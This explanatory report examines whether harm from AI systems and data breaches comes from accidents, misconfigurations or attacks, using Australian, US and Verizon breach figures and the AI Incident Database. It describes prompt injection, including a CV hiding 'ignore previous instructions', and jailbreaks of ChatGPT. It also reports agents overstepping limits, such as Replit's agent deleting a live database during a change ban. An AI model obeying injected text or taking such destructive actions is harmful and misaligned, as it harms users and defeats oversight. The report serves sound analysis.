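# Carelessness and deliberate attack as sources of harm from AI systems

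## What counts as an accident, a misconfiguration and an attack

Fraudsters use AI systems to imitate voices, and outsiders trick the systems into handing over data. Employees leave the systems' files open to the internet. AI programs that act on a user's behalf sometimes delete or publish the wrong thing during ordinary work. Companies, regulators and researchers have to decide how much effort to put into preventing each of these problems, and records of past incidents are an obvious guide. But two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same records, depending on what they call an attack and how they measure harm.

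Decisions of this kind usually start from a *threat model*, a statement of what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, and how. A clinic that lets an AI program answer its mail might write down that a stranger could obtain patient records by sending a message with hidden instructions, and that the program could attach the wrong patient's file to a reply. In computer security, the term tends to refer to deliberate attacks. The *threat modeling* entry in the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of a system, which leaves no obvious place for a careless employee. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a handbook for federal agencies, is broader and lists human error, equipment failure and natural disaster as sources of threat alongside hostile attacks. It gives the example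 of a server that goes offline. The cause could be a flood of traffic from an attacker, sabotage by an administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut, and it can't be identified from the outage alone.

### Attacks, misconfigurations and accidents

An *attack* is an event in which a person intends to cause harm or gain access without permission, as when a thief guesses an employee's password and copies the customer list. It need not succeed. ASPR's *Appendix B*, a glossary from the preparedness office of the US health department, repeats NIST's definition of an attack as malicious activity that "attempts to" collect, disrupt or destroy information. Counts of attacks can therefore include failed attempts, while an accident enters the record only once it has done harm. A firm that logs ten thousand blocked password guesses and one misdirected email cannot conclude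 from those counts that attackers cause nearly all of its losses.

A *misconfiguration* is a setting, permission or credential that someone, without intending harm, has left in a state that allows it. For example, an engineer might make a storage folder public for an afternoon's test and forget to close it. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), a ranking by the non-profit organisation OWASP, moved misconfiguration from fifth place in 2021 to second. It gives misconfiguration as an example of a root cause and the exposure of sensitive data as an example of a symptom, so a misconfiguration can sit in a system for years without hurting anyone. According to OWASP's description of the category, which myctrl.tools reproduces on its *Security Misconfiguration* page, every application tested had some form of it. If that is right, an investigator who looks hard enough will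 find a wrong setting near almost any incident, so the useful test is whether the harm would have happened without it.

An *accident* is harm that nobody intended, whether it comes from a person's mistake, a misconfiguration or an AI system's own action. For example, a clerk might mistakenly mail the salary list to the whole company. An *accidental exposure* is an accident in which private data becomes readable by people who should not see it, whether or not anyone reads it. The engineer's forgotten folder becomes one as soon as somebody stores private files there. West Virginia University's *Taxonomy of Threat Sources*, a table published for its staff, describes accidental threats as mistakes that people make "in the course of executing their everyday responsibilities". That description would also fit an AI program that errs at its job, but the table covers only users and administrators.

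Engineers have long used "safety" for protection from unintentional harm and "security" for protection from intentional harm (Lin, Sun and Shroff, *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, 2025). Lin and colleagues give the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number that the sender computes from the text, lets the receiver notice random corruption, but it is useless against an adversary who alters the text and computes a new checksum. Stopping the adversary takes a secret key. The two problems need different tools, so funding work on one does not automatically protect against the other. In AI the meanings have shifted, and they point out that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report counts malicious use as a safety matter. A programme called "AI safety" may therefore spend much of its effort on attackers.

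### AI agents and prompt injection

An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or sending mail, and carries them out through tools. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with a modest example, in which the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and lost money, partly because employees talked it into steep discounts. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent, because a person has to act on the answer before anything happens.

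Definitions differ in how independently a system must work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires it to work "with little to no human oversight", which would exclude a coding assistant whose user approves every command. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) requires only that a language model decide which tools to call and act on the results. The looser definition seems better for counting accidents, because users can approve commands without reading them and still lose their files.

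*Prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in text an AI agent will read, so that the agent follows the attacker. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model treats this text as an instruction. David C explains that the model is vulnerable because it receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between an instruction and the material it applies to. If the model can also send mail or open files, the attacker can make it use those tools. The damage then depends heavily on the permissions somebody gave the model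 in advance.

### Three questions about one incident

Asking whether an incident was an accident or an attack combines three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

| Case | Did anyone intend harm? | Was a setting or permission wrong? | Did an AI agent choose the harmful action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer database stands open to the internet and nobody reads it | No | Yes | No |
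| A thief finds the same database and copies it | Yes | Yes | No |
| An agent publishes an internal file while doing its task | No | Arguable | Yes |
| An agent forwards private mail because of hidden instructions in a message | Yes | Arguable | Yes |

The open database is an accidental exposure as long as nobody finds it. Once a thief does, it becomes a *mixed-cause incident*, in which an attacker exploits someone else's misconfiguration or neglect. The engineer who left it open was equally careless in both cases, and closing the database would have prevented both. Recording the theft only as an "attack" omits that information.

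The agent that publishes a file is harder to classify. Wang and colleagues cite coding agents that used employees' accounts to push internal screenshots to public repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep code. Nobody meant any harm, and the agents chose the action. It is unclear whether a permission was wrong, since the employees presumably had good reason to be able to publish and the agents worked with the same rights. Wang and colleagues label the cause "unchecked authority", their term for a high-impact action taken without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would have required. A reader could fairly call that either a misconfiguration or an error by the agent.

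Reports can be wrong about whether a person or an AI system caused the harm. A headline said that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but when Wang and colleagues checked the story against its sources, they found that the broadcaster had investigated and blamed human error. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, has a classification scheme with one field for whether a human or an AI system was the main cause and another for intent. However, software assigned the labels automatically, and the scheme has no field for misconfiguration.

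Intent is the hardest of the three to classify. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) sorted more than 200 cases from that database into intentional and unintentional harm, while acknowledging that intent is a spectrum. Many cases fall in between, where a developer failed to consider the consequences or recklessly ignored harm that was easy to foresee. Outsiders rarely see how the company made its decisions, so Hoffmann treats these cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. The rule is sensible, but it means doubtful cases tend to be counted as accidents. It is also unclear whether all deliberate exploitation counts as an attack. The office workers who persuaded Claude to give them discounts were exploiting it, but it would be odd to call them attackers.

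### Two kinds of attacker

Some people use AI as a tool against others, and some attack an AI system that somebody else has deployed. Hoffmann calls the tool users' conduct AI misuse and gives the example of state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China who used ChatGPT for phishing, the sending of messages that trick people into giving up passwords. The victims there need never have touched an AI system. For attacks on AI systems, one of Hoffmann's examples is a set of flaws that researchers found in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The flaws would have let an attacker change the assistant's responses or leak the developer's data, so the people at risk were its own users. (Hoffmann also has a category for developers who build a harmful product on purpose, such as an app that makes fake nude pictures of real people.)

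The same person can do both, as when a user attacks a chatbot's safeguards in order to misuse it for help with malware. The distinction between attack and misuse still works for most purposes, though, and it determines which incidents to count when calculating what share of harm is intentional. Suppose a company wants to know whether outsiders or its own settings pose the greater risk to its new agent. A fraud in which someone elsewhere clones a voice to rob a pensioner is irrelevant, because no permission the company could change would have stopped it. A database that includes such frauds will show a larger share of intentional harm than a catalogue of deployed agents, even if the agents fail in the same ways. When Wang and colleagues chose incidents to re-run, they excluded those in which the agent's own owner was malicious, so their figures are of little use for studying AI as a criminal's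 tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leans towards misuse. Under malicious use, its contents list has entries for criminal activity, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks, but no separate entry for attacks on AI systems.

### Two formulas for a share of harm

A claim that accidents cause most harm may rest on either of two calculations:

Share by count = number of accidents ÷ number of all incidents

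Share by severity = summed severity of accidents ÷ summed severity of all incidents

Severity can be measured by the number of people affected, the money lost or anything else that applies to every incident in the set. NIST treats risk as a function of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, and the percentage of incidents in each category reflects only the likelihood.

The share of harm attributed to accidents can depend heavily on whether incidents or affected people are counted. In a hypothetical year, eight accidents expose the data of 1,000 people each, and two attacks expose the data of 500,000 people each. Accidents make up 80% of the incidents but affect only 8,000 of the 1,008,000 people, or about 0.8%.

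Suppose every incident is either an accident or an attack. If p is accidents' share of incidents, and r is the severity of the average attack divided by the severity of the average accident, then accidents' share of the total harm is p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × r). In the example, p is 0.8 and r is 500, so accidents cause 0.8 ÷ 100.8 of the harm, or about 0.8%. With p still at 0.8, accidents and attacks do equal harm when r is 4. Above that, accidents cause less than half of the harm even though they outnumber attacks four to one.

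Shares by severity have weaknesses too. A single event can change them greatly. If one more accident in the invented year had exposed a million people, the accidents' share by severity would have risen from 0.8% to about 50%, while their share by count would have risen only from 80% to 82%. Real breach statistics are similarly sensitive, and people disagree about how much rare, very large losses should influence protective effort. Shares by severity also depend on the unit of harm. If harm is measured in people exposed, an agent that wipes a company's only copy of its accounts has done none, and exposing a thousand people's data counts the same whether nobody ever opened it or a thief sold it.

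Shares can also add up to more than 100%, because one incident can have several causes. Suppose that out of ten incidents, three involve only a misconfiguration, two involve only an attack, three involve an attacker exploiting a misconfiguration, and two are agent errors with no wrong setting involved. Misconfiguration then plays a part in 60% of incidents, attacks in 50% and agent errors in 20%, a total of 130%. A pie chart is unsuitable for these overlapping shares. If the compiler allows only one label per incident, the shares depend on how the three mixed cases are labelled. Accidents make up 50% of incidents if the mixed cases are labelled as attacks, but the share not classed as attacks rises to 80% if they are labelled as carelessness.

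Wang and colleagues use both methods. One of their tables sorts 108 replications (offline rebuilds of 96 reported incidents) by root cause. It counts a replication with two causes in both rows, so the rows add up to 110. For their catalogue of 199 incidents, they instead picked the one cause closest to the agent's decision, so those figures add up to 199. Choosing one cause can leave out information. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a ban on changes. Nobody had attacked the agent. It had a standing rule against changes, a task that seemed to require a change, and the credentials to make it, and a catalogue with one label per incident can record only one of these as the cause.

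## What breach notifications and breach reports show

Records of AI incidents are recent, and most depend on what journalists and volunteers happen to notice. Ordinary data breaches have been recorded for longer, because many governments require organisations to report them, and some regulators publish the causes. These statistics are a reasonable place to start because an AI agent can make many of the same mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person or leaving a folder open to the internet. Hacking accounts for 1% of the breaches in one set of American health records and 81% in another. Much of this difference comes from who has to report and how serious a breach must be before it counts.

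### How a breach enters the statistics

Australia's Notifiable Data Breaches scheme has run since 2018. Under it, federal agencies and the businesses covered by the country's Privacy Act report breaches to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report* (2025) says an organisation must report a breach when three conditions are met: someone has lost personal information, or has seen or disclosed it without authorisation; serious harm to at least one person is likely; and the organisation has not managed to prevent that harm in time.

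The last condition probably excludes more accidents than attacks. Suppose a clerk emails a medical file to the wrong patient, who phones to say so and deletes it. The clinic can reasonably conclude that no serious harm will follow, so it doesn't have to report the error. A clinic whose files a ransomware gang has copied would find it harder to justify not reporting. OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report* (2024) describes an organisation that paid a ransom and argued that no notifiable breach had occurred, because the criminals had assured it that they had destroyed the data. The regulator holds that paying is not enough, because a reasonable person would not trust that assurance.

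A different bias works in the other direction, because attackers try to hide and careless employees usually don't, so some attacks are never noticed. In the first half of 2024, organisations noticed 62% of their human errors within ten days but only 53% of attacks. Accidental exposures can also go unnoticed. The OAIC describes a company that made a storage folder public so that a partner could develop an app, then forgot to make it private before customers began uploading scans of their identity documents. At a health provider, an employee made a folder of patient referrals public by mistake. In both cases an outside security researcher found the folder and told its owner. Otherwise, the regulator might never have learned of either exposure.

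Rising totals are hard to interpret for the same reason. Boag, a general manager at the regulator, attributed the record number of notifications in 2024 partly to continuing security problems and partly to organisations getting better at detecting and reporting breaches.

The organisation that suffered the breach also supplies the information about its cause. The regulator records one source for each breach, choosing the dominant or most likely one where there are several. The three main categories are "malicious or criminal attack", "human error" and "system fault", which means a process error that no person directly caused. Human errors and system faults are both accidents. Besides hacking, the attack category includes employees misusing their access and thieves stealing paper files. The regulator recorded the two open folders as human error because nobody was known to have exploited them.

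### Attack and error in Australia

The OAIC received 1,205 notifications in 2025, of which 716, or 59%, involved malicious or criminal activity, according to its *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025* (2026). The table covers a longer period. Its figures for 2021 come from FST Media's *Human error behind 74pc of govt data breaches* and those for late 2025 from IDM's *Data Breach Notifications Hit Record Highs* (2026), both trade-press reports on OAIC data. The OAIC published the other figures. From 2021 onwards, the percentages are shares of all notifications.

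| Period | Notifications | Attack | Human error | System fault, unknown or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2019 | 245 | 62% | 34% | 4% |
| January–June 2021 | 446 | 289 (65%) | 134 (30%) | 23 (5%) |
| January–June 2024 | 527 | 354 (67%) | 156 (30%) | 17 (3%) |
| July–December 2024 | 595 | 404 (68%) | 170 (29%) | 21 (4%) |
| January–June 2025 | 532 | 308 (58%) | 193 (36%) | 31 (6%) |
| July–December 2025 | 670 | 405 (60%) | 194 (29%) | 71 (11%) |

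The regulator's own percentages are sometimes a point higher because its charts leave out notifications with an unknown or "other" source. This is why SBS News' *Australia's worst year for data breaches* reported 69% attack, 29% human error and 2% system fault for late 2024.

A year later the attack share had fallen from 68% to 60%, although the number of attacks barely changed (404 and then 405). Human errors rose by 24 and the remaining breaches by 50, which is two-thirds of the total increase. Those remaining breaches, 71 in all, were system faults or had a source that was still unknown or fitted no category. If all 71 were system faults, accidents would make up 40% of the half-year's notifications, but if they were all attacks, the attack share would be 71%, higher than the year before. The fall therefore does not establish a shift towards carelessness, and it may disappear once the regulator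 has settled the open cases.

In *Latest notifiable data breach statistics for January to June 2025*, Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, drew attention to a significant increase in human error, from 29% to 37% of breaches. Most of that increase came from a fall in attacks. Errors rose by 23 while attacks fell by 96, and if attacks had stayed at 404, the error share would have been about 31%. *OAIC's Notifiable Data Breaches statistic dashboard*, a summary by the law firm Sparke Helmore, adds that nearly all types of error became more common and that the drop in attacks was most notable among cyber incidents. By the second half of the year, attacks had risen again and the error share was back at 29%, although there were just as many errors as before.

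Human error looks much less important when breaches are measured by the number of people affected instead of the number of incidents. OAIC reported that in late 2024 the average attack affected 9,655 people and the average human error affected 79. Multiplying by the number of notifications gives roughly 3.9 million people for attacks and 13,000 for errors. Human error therefore accounted for 29% of notifications but only about 0.3% of the people affected by either cause. A few very large hacks raise the average for attacks, but the medians also differ, at 81 people for attacks and one for errors. The most common error was emailing personal information to the wrong address, which happened in 71 of the 170 human error cases.

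Mistakes occasionally affect many people. In the first half of 2024, breaches caused by human error affected an average of 1,405 people, about eighteen times as many as in the second half, although the median was only two. A few unintended publications and misdirected emails must have accounted for most of the people affected by errors. Errors still accounted for only about 1% of the people affected by all breaches in that period, because one attack affected more than 10 million Australians.

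A single letter that gives a violent ex-partner someone's new address can do more damage than a leak of ten thousand email addresses. Measuring harm in money has its own problems. Kind cites an average breach cost of $4.26 million for 2024, which comes from a survey of companies by IBM, a seller of security products and services. Because the average covers all causes, it can't show whether accidents cost less than attacks. It can also hardly describe the typical Australian error, which exposes one person's details. Companies with much larger breaches must dominate IBM's sample.

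### Why neighbouring schemes disagree

New South Wales has its own notification scheme for state agencies, councils and public universities. Agencies must report breaches likely to result in serious harm, a threshold similar to the national one, but the results are very different. Of the 87 notifications from July to December 2025, 87% involved human error and 24% involved an attack, according to the state Information and Privacy Commission's *Mandatory Notification of Data Breach Scheme Data Snapshot* (2026).

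Labelling explains a small part of the gap between New South Wales and the national scheme. New South Wales lets an agency name several causes for one breach, and 17% of notifications had more than one. Even if the commission had counted all of these only as attacks, human error would still account for about 70% of notifications, compared with 29% in the national scheme.

The difference in which organisations the schemes cover probably matters more. The national scheme includes shops, banks and private clinics, while the state scheme covers only public bodies. In early 2024, the OAIC recorded 26 attacks and three human errors among retailers, but 14 attacks and 28 human errors in education. Both sectors had the same law, regulator and reporting rules, yet the share of breaches caused by human error was 10% in retail and 64% in education.

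Public bodies suffer attacks as well as making mistakes. Federal agencies reported 63 breaches in that half-year, and 44 of them were attacks. In 41 of the 44, someone used social engineering or impersonation, typically posing as a customer and using genuine identity details to get into the customer's account. State agencies and councils may suffer fewer of these attacks because they hold fewer accounts worth breaking into. Three years earlier, in the first half of 2021, human error caused 74% of the federal government's breaches, FST Media reported. Either impersonation has grown quickly since then or agencies have become better at recognising and reporting it.

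The New South Wales numbers are also small. Four notifications from universities accounted for 519,185 of the 533,398 people affected, or 97%. Two of those breaches involved human error and two involved an attack, so we can't tell from the totals which cause exposed more people. In the first seven months of the state's mandatory scheme, agencies sent 52 notifications, mostly about misdirected emails and information released by mistake. IPC NSW's *Mandatory Notification of Data Breach Scheme Trends Report* (2024) does not compare these with notifications under the older voluntary scheme because the two schemes had different thresholds.

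Most incidents reported in neighbouring Victoria, where the reporting threshold is very low, are accidents or errors. Public bodies there report security incidents voluntarily to the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), which wants to be told about an email with sensitive personal details even if the wrong recipient deleted it at once. OVIC's *Incident Insights Report* (2026) covers 529 notifications from the second half of 2025. Of these, 421 (80%) involved an accident or error, 35 (7%) an intentional or malicious act, and 73 a failure of a system or process. Mistakes with post or email alone accounted for 68% of the incidents.

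Even the 7% includes more than attacks. Almost half of the intentional cases involved the organisations' own staff. Some had looked at client records without a work reason, which is an attack if the term covers any access without permission. But one had deliberately put confidential information into ChatGPT to produce a report, and presumably had no other aim. OVIC mentions other cases that involved an AI tool but no attacker, including a meeting recorder that captured a conversation about law enforcement. It doesn't count AI incidents separately, so these examples don't show how common such incidents are.

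A single organisation can also shift Victoria's percentages. Errors made up 60% of notifications in the first half of 2025. The share then jumped to 80%, partly because in October a water company, Greater Western Water, stopped sending monthly reports about data problems from a change of billing system. Notifications of failures fell from 191 to 73. Errors rose from 335 to 421, a smaller change than the percentages suggest.

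### Small and large breaches in American health care

The clearest evidence on thresholds comes from the United States, where one law requires healthcare providers, health insurers and clearinghouses (which process claims data) to report breaches of every size. The *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, from the US health department's Office for Civil Rights, explains the rules and gives the figures for 2024. If someone uses or discloses patient data in a way the privacy rules don't allow, the organisation must treat it as a breach unless it can show a low probability that the data were compromised. The law makes exceptions for some innocent mistakes, such as when an employee opens the wrong record in good faith and does nothing further with it. Properly encrypted data are also exempt.

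An organisation reports a breach that affects 500 or more people to the department when it notifies the patients, at most 60 days after discovering the breach. It can report smaller breaches annually. In both cases, it selects a single cause on the form.

| Breaches in 2024 | Reports | Hacking or IT incident | Unauthorised access or disclosure | Hacking's share of people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
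| 500 people or more | 663 | 534 (81%) | 108 (16%) | 99% |
| Fewer than 500 people | 74,299 | 885 (1%) | 69,773 (94%) | 23% |
| All sizes | 74,962 | 1,419 (2%) | 69,881 (93%) | 99% |

Hacking causes four out of five large hospital breaches, but only one in fifty when small breaches are included. Any scheme that counts only incidents above a certain size will overstate the share caused by attacks if accidents tend to be smaller.

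The threshold has much less effect on the number of people affected, because the small breaches together involved only about 341,000 people and the large ones about 243 million. One ransomware attack on a clearinghouse accounted for some 192 million of the people in large breaches. Without that attack, hacking would still account for 97% of the rest. Across breaches of all sizes, the average hacking incident affected about 170,000 people and the average report of any other kind about 22, a ratio of nearly 8,000 to one. Other reports outnumbered hacking incidents by only 52 to one, so hacking affected far more people in total.

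These categories do not exactly match the distinction between attack and accident. "Hacking or IT incident" includes some cases where patient data ended up on public websites, while "unauthorised access or disclosure" covers both misdirected letters and employees deliberately reading the records of colleagues or relatives. The small breaches therefore include an unknown number of intentional acts. But the largest breach in the unauthorised category was an accident in which a contractor posted data about 483,126 people on its website. Those people made up 38% of everyone affected by large breaches of this type.

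More recent figures for large breaches are similar. Hacking and other IT incidents made up 77.6% of large breaches in the first half of 2025 and 96.8% of the records involved, according to HIPAA Guide's *Biggest Healthcare Data Breaches in H1 2025*. Healthcare Innovation's *2025 Healthcare Data Breach Report Highlights Decline and Emerging Trends* reports that over the whole year, unauthorised access and disclosure rose by 17.4% while hacking fell slightly. It also notes that organisations increasingly withhold the root cause. This makes it harder to check whether they chose the right category.

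UK law requires organisations to tell the Information Commissioner's Office about a personal data breach unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. This is a lower bar than Australia's "serious harm", so more small accidents should reach the British regulator. Its published data separate "cyber" from "non-cyber" incidents, but these categories do not correspond to attack and accident. Cyber incidents include misconfigured servers that nobody attacked, and non-cyber incidents include the theft of paper files.

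### The falling share of errors in Verizon's reports

Security professionals often cite the yearly breach report from the American telecoms company Verizon. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. It sorts them into patterns, including "system intrusion", which consists mainly of elaborate hacking and ransomware attacks, and "miscellaneous errors", such as misdirected mail and wrong settings. Errors fell from 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition to 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. Over the same editions, system intrusion rose from 36% to 53% and then 61%.

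Multiplying these shares by each edition's total number of breaches shows whether errors became rarer or other breaches became more common. The 2024 edition covered 10,626 confirmed breaches, and the 2025 edition covered 12,195.

| Edition | Confirmed breaches | Miscellaneous errors | System intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,626 | 25%, about 2,700 | 36%, about 3,800 |
| 2025 | 12,195 | 12%, about 1,500 | 53%, about 6,500 |
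| 2026 | over 22,000 | 8%, about 1,800 | 61%, about 13,400 |

Errors fell in number and share between the 2024 and 2025 editions. After that, their number rose by about a fifth, but their share fell from 12% to 8% because the number of intrusions doubled. The smaller share is therefore not a sign that employees had become more careful, at least for the breaches in this collection.

The counts, too, are doubtful evidence of a real trend. Verizon draws on almost a hundred contributors, including law enforcement, forensic firms, law firms and cyber insurers. A company that has sent a spreadsheet to the wrong customer has little reason to call any of these, whereas a company whose computers a ransomware gang has locked may call all four. The 2024 edition linked a rise in errors to new contributors that receive mandatory breach notifications. The 25% figure that makes the later decline look so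 steep therefore partly reflects who joined that year. If the other contributors have since supplied many more cases, the share of errors would fall even if people made them just as often.

The figures for small and medium-sized businesses support this suspicion. Verizon counted 7,152 confirmed breaches at these firms, nearly a third of its total, and three attack patterns account for 100% of them after rounding. People at these firms probably also made mistakes that nobody reported to a contributor, such as emailing a customer list to the wrong person. Without these firms, errors make up about 12% of breaches instead of 8%.

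Breach counts also depend on how a breach is defined. Verizon counts only confirmed disclosure to an unauthorised party, not potential exposure, so a database left open for a year doesn't qualify unless someone can show that an outsider read it. Most ransomware gangs want the victim to know what they took, which makes those breaches easier to confirm.

Errors are still among the top three breach patterns in education, health care, public administration, real estate and miscellaneous services. In public administration, insiders played a part in 44% of breaches, compared with 1% in retail. Verizon points to the volume of letters and messages that public bodies send, some of which go to the wrong place. The Australian regulator also found many errors in education and few in retail, which makes it more likely that the differences between sectors are real. By region, errors reach the top three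 only in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. This could reflect European notification laws as much as European habits, since Verizon warns that reporting requirements and the location of its contributors affect the comparison.

A school deciding between better passwords and a check on outgoing mail should therefore give little weight to the global 8%. Figures for the education sector are more useful, and the school's own log of mistakes may be even more useful.

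The headline percentages can also leave out careless use of AI. In a separate dataset from software that monitors for sensitive data leaving company devices, use of AI services without the employer's approval was the third most common non-malicious action by insiders in 2025, and its share was four times the previous year's. The material uploaded was most often source code. The share of employees who regularly use AI on work devices rose from 15% to 45%, so some increase was to be expected. Most of these uploads are probably not confirmed breaches by Verizon's definition, in which case they would not be included in its count of errors.

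### Unpatched flaws and other mixed causes

Some breaches that count as attacks also depend on carelessness. When a software maker discovers a flaw, it usually issues a patch, but customers take days or months to install it. Until they do, an attacker who knows about the flaw can use it to get in. According to the 2026 edition of Verizon's report, attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches, ahead of stolen or guessed login details at 13%. The 31% is a share of the 19,905 breaches left after Verizon set aside errors and misuse by insiders. It amounts to about 6,200 breaches, or 28% of the whole collection.

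Verizon removes errors before calculating this figure, so every breach in it counts as an attack. If a firm ignores a patch for three months and a ransomware gang then uses the flaw to steal its customer list, Verizon records the breach as an intrusion through a software flaw and doesn't count the firm's neglect in the 8% for errors. This is a mixed-cause incident, like the earlier example of theft from an open database.

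Organisations are often slow to patch software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Organisations in Verizon's data fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

It is unclear how many of the 6,200 breaches involved neglect. If the victim had had a reasonable time to install a patch in more than about 29% of them, neglected patches would have contributed to more breaches than all the errors Verizon classifies as miscellaneous. That seems quite possible given how slowly organisations patch. But attackers exploit some flaws before any patch exists, and Verizon reports that such "zero days" are increasing. The median organisation also had 50% more critical flaws to fix than in the previous year. A security team that works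 through a growing list in a sensible order has not really been careless if attackers exploit a flaw it has not yet reached.

Passwords raise the same problem. In its 2024 investigations, the HHS Office for Civil Rights often found that an organisation had introduced stronger login checks, such as multi-factor authentication (which requires a second proof of identity), only after a breach, although the risk of stolen passwords was already well known. Verizon examined the cloud accounts of companies that provide services to others and found that half of the problems with weak passwords and wrong permissions were still unfixed after almost eight months. An intruder who uses one of these accounts is an attacker, but the supplier may have had months to fix the weakness.

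Regulators sometimes hold the company that was attacked responsible, even when the attack is not in doubt. In October 2022, attackers obtained the personal information of millions of customers of Medibank, an Australian health insurer, and it later appeared on the dark web. The OAIC, the Australian regulator, reports that it took Medibank to court, alleging that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to protect the information of 9.7 million people. The one-source rule would almost certainly classify a case like this as an attack, although the court case is entirely about what the company neglected to do.

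The method in New South Wales preserves more of this information because an agency can tick both human error and attack. In an example from OVIC, whose form also allows several answers, someone impersonated another person, and a staff member then disclosed information they should have withheld. Recording this only as an attack would suggest that the organisation needs better defences against outsiders, while recording it only as an error would suggest that staff need more training. Requiring staff to call back on a known number before disclosing anything would deal with both the impersonation and the error.

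## Two readings of the AI Incident Database

Breach statistics rarely show whether an AI system was involved. The AI Incident Database, a public archive launched in November 2020, collects cases in which one was. Two classifications of its entries produced conflicting results, in large part because their labels and dates differed. Hoffmann, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that most incidents were unintentional, while a tracker run by researchers at MIT tagged 51% of them as intentional. Neither result is much help in estimating how often outsiders attack a deployed AI system.

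### How an event gets into the database

The database's founders wanted to copy aviation, where a shared public record of accidents has helped airlines and manufacturers avoid repeating them. But air accidents are investigated by specialists, while the database's editors depend on what other people have published. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed a March 2025 copy containing 962 incidents and 4,743 supporting reports, mostly news and trade articles. By November 2026, the database's incident numbers had passed 1,800.

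Anyone can submit a report through a web form, and an editor then reviews it, but a small group supplies most of the reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932, or 84%. Most contributors read about an incident and submit the article, though some run searches or set up keyword alerts. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people had each submitted hundreds of reports, and that the most active were current or former editors.

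An incident is an event in which an AI system played a part in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to check that there was a specific event, that an identifiable AI system helped cause the harm, that the harm was real or narrowly avoided, and that the evidence is adequate. To judge causation, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A scam that uses a cloned voice passes this test even if the cloning software worked as its maker intended. If a bank employee stops the victim's transfer at the last moment, the event still counts as near harm. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't count, because its safeguard worked. Editors file a weakness that has not yet caused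 harm as an "issue" rather than an incident.

The database's editors record allegations without investigating them. They also count each incident once, whatever its size. A Taiwanese ring's alleged use of voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people therefore has the same weight in percentages of incidents as a delivery robot's crash into a Chicago bus shelter.

### What the press and the editors notice

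Before a contributor can submit an article, someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and tell a person who will publish it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that each step filters out some kinds of incident more than others. A shocking answer from an American chatbot is very likely to reach the database, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably isn't, because perhaps none of the people affected can afford to pursue it. Hoffmann thinks the database may contain too few of these less spectacular harms compared with deliberate misuse, which has driven much of the recent debate about generative AI.

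The editors' own research also affects the mix of incidents. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) covers the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026. The two largest groups are scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents, and political influence operations, with 25. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election and searched the local press for earlier cases. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 political incidents concern Kosovo, so one editor's decision produced more than half of the second-largest group. The same batch contains a cluster of self-driving car incidents, which would have raised the share of accidents. Atherton warns readers not to treat either cluster as a measure of how often such harm occurs.

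### Hoffmann's six mechanisms

Hoffmann sorted incidents by how the harm came about. Three of the six mechanisms involve an intention to harm and three do not.

| Mechanism | Intentional? | How the harm happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes | A developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | Online marketplaces allegedly rigged their search results against competitors |
| AI misuse | Yes | A user turns a system to a harmful purpose its developer did not intend | Forum users cloned celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings |
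| Attack on an AI system | Yes | An attacker exploits a weakness in the system | Users wrote prompts that got ChatGPT past its safeguards |
| AI failure | No | The system makes an error, malfunctions or gives biased results | Software in Arkansas miscalculated the home care due to more than 19% of the people in a programme |
| Failure of human oversight | No | A person who should catch an error lets it through | Reviewers accepted a flawed program's findings of cheating in English tests, and the UK cancelled visas |
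| Integration harm | No | A working system does harm in the place where somebody uses it | Starbucks's scheduling software left staff with unpredictable hours |

Hoffmann derived these mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that the center had already annotated. Those incidents were not randomly selected, and the database had grown by over 50% since that work began in 2023. To check that the mechanisms still fit, Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 incidents from the database.

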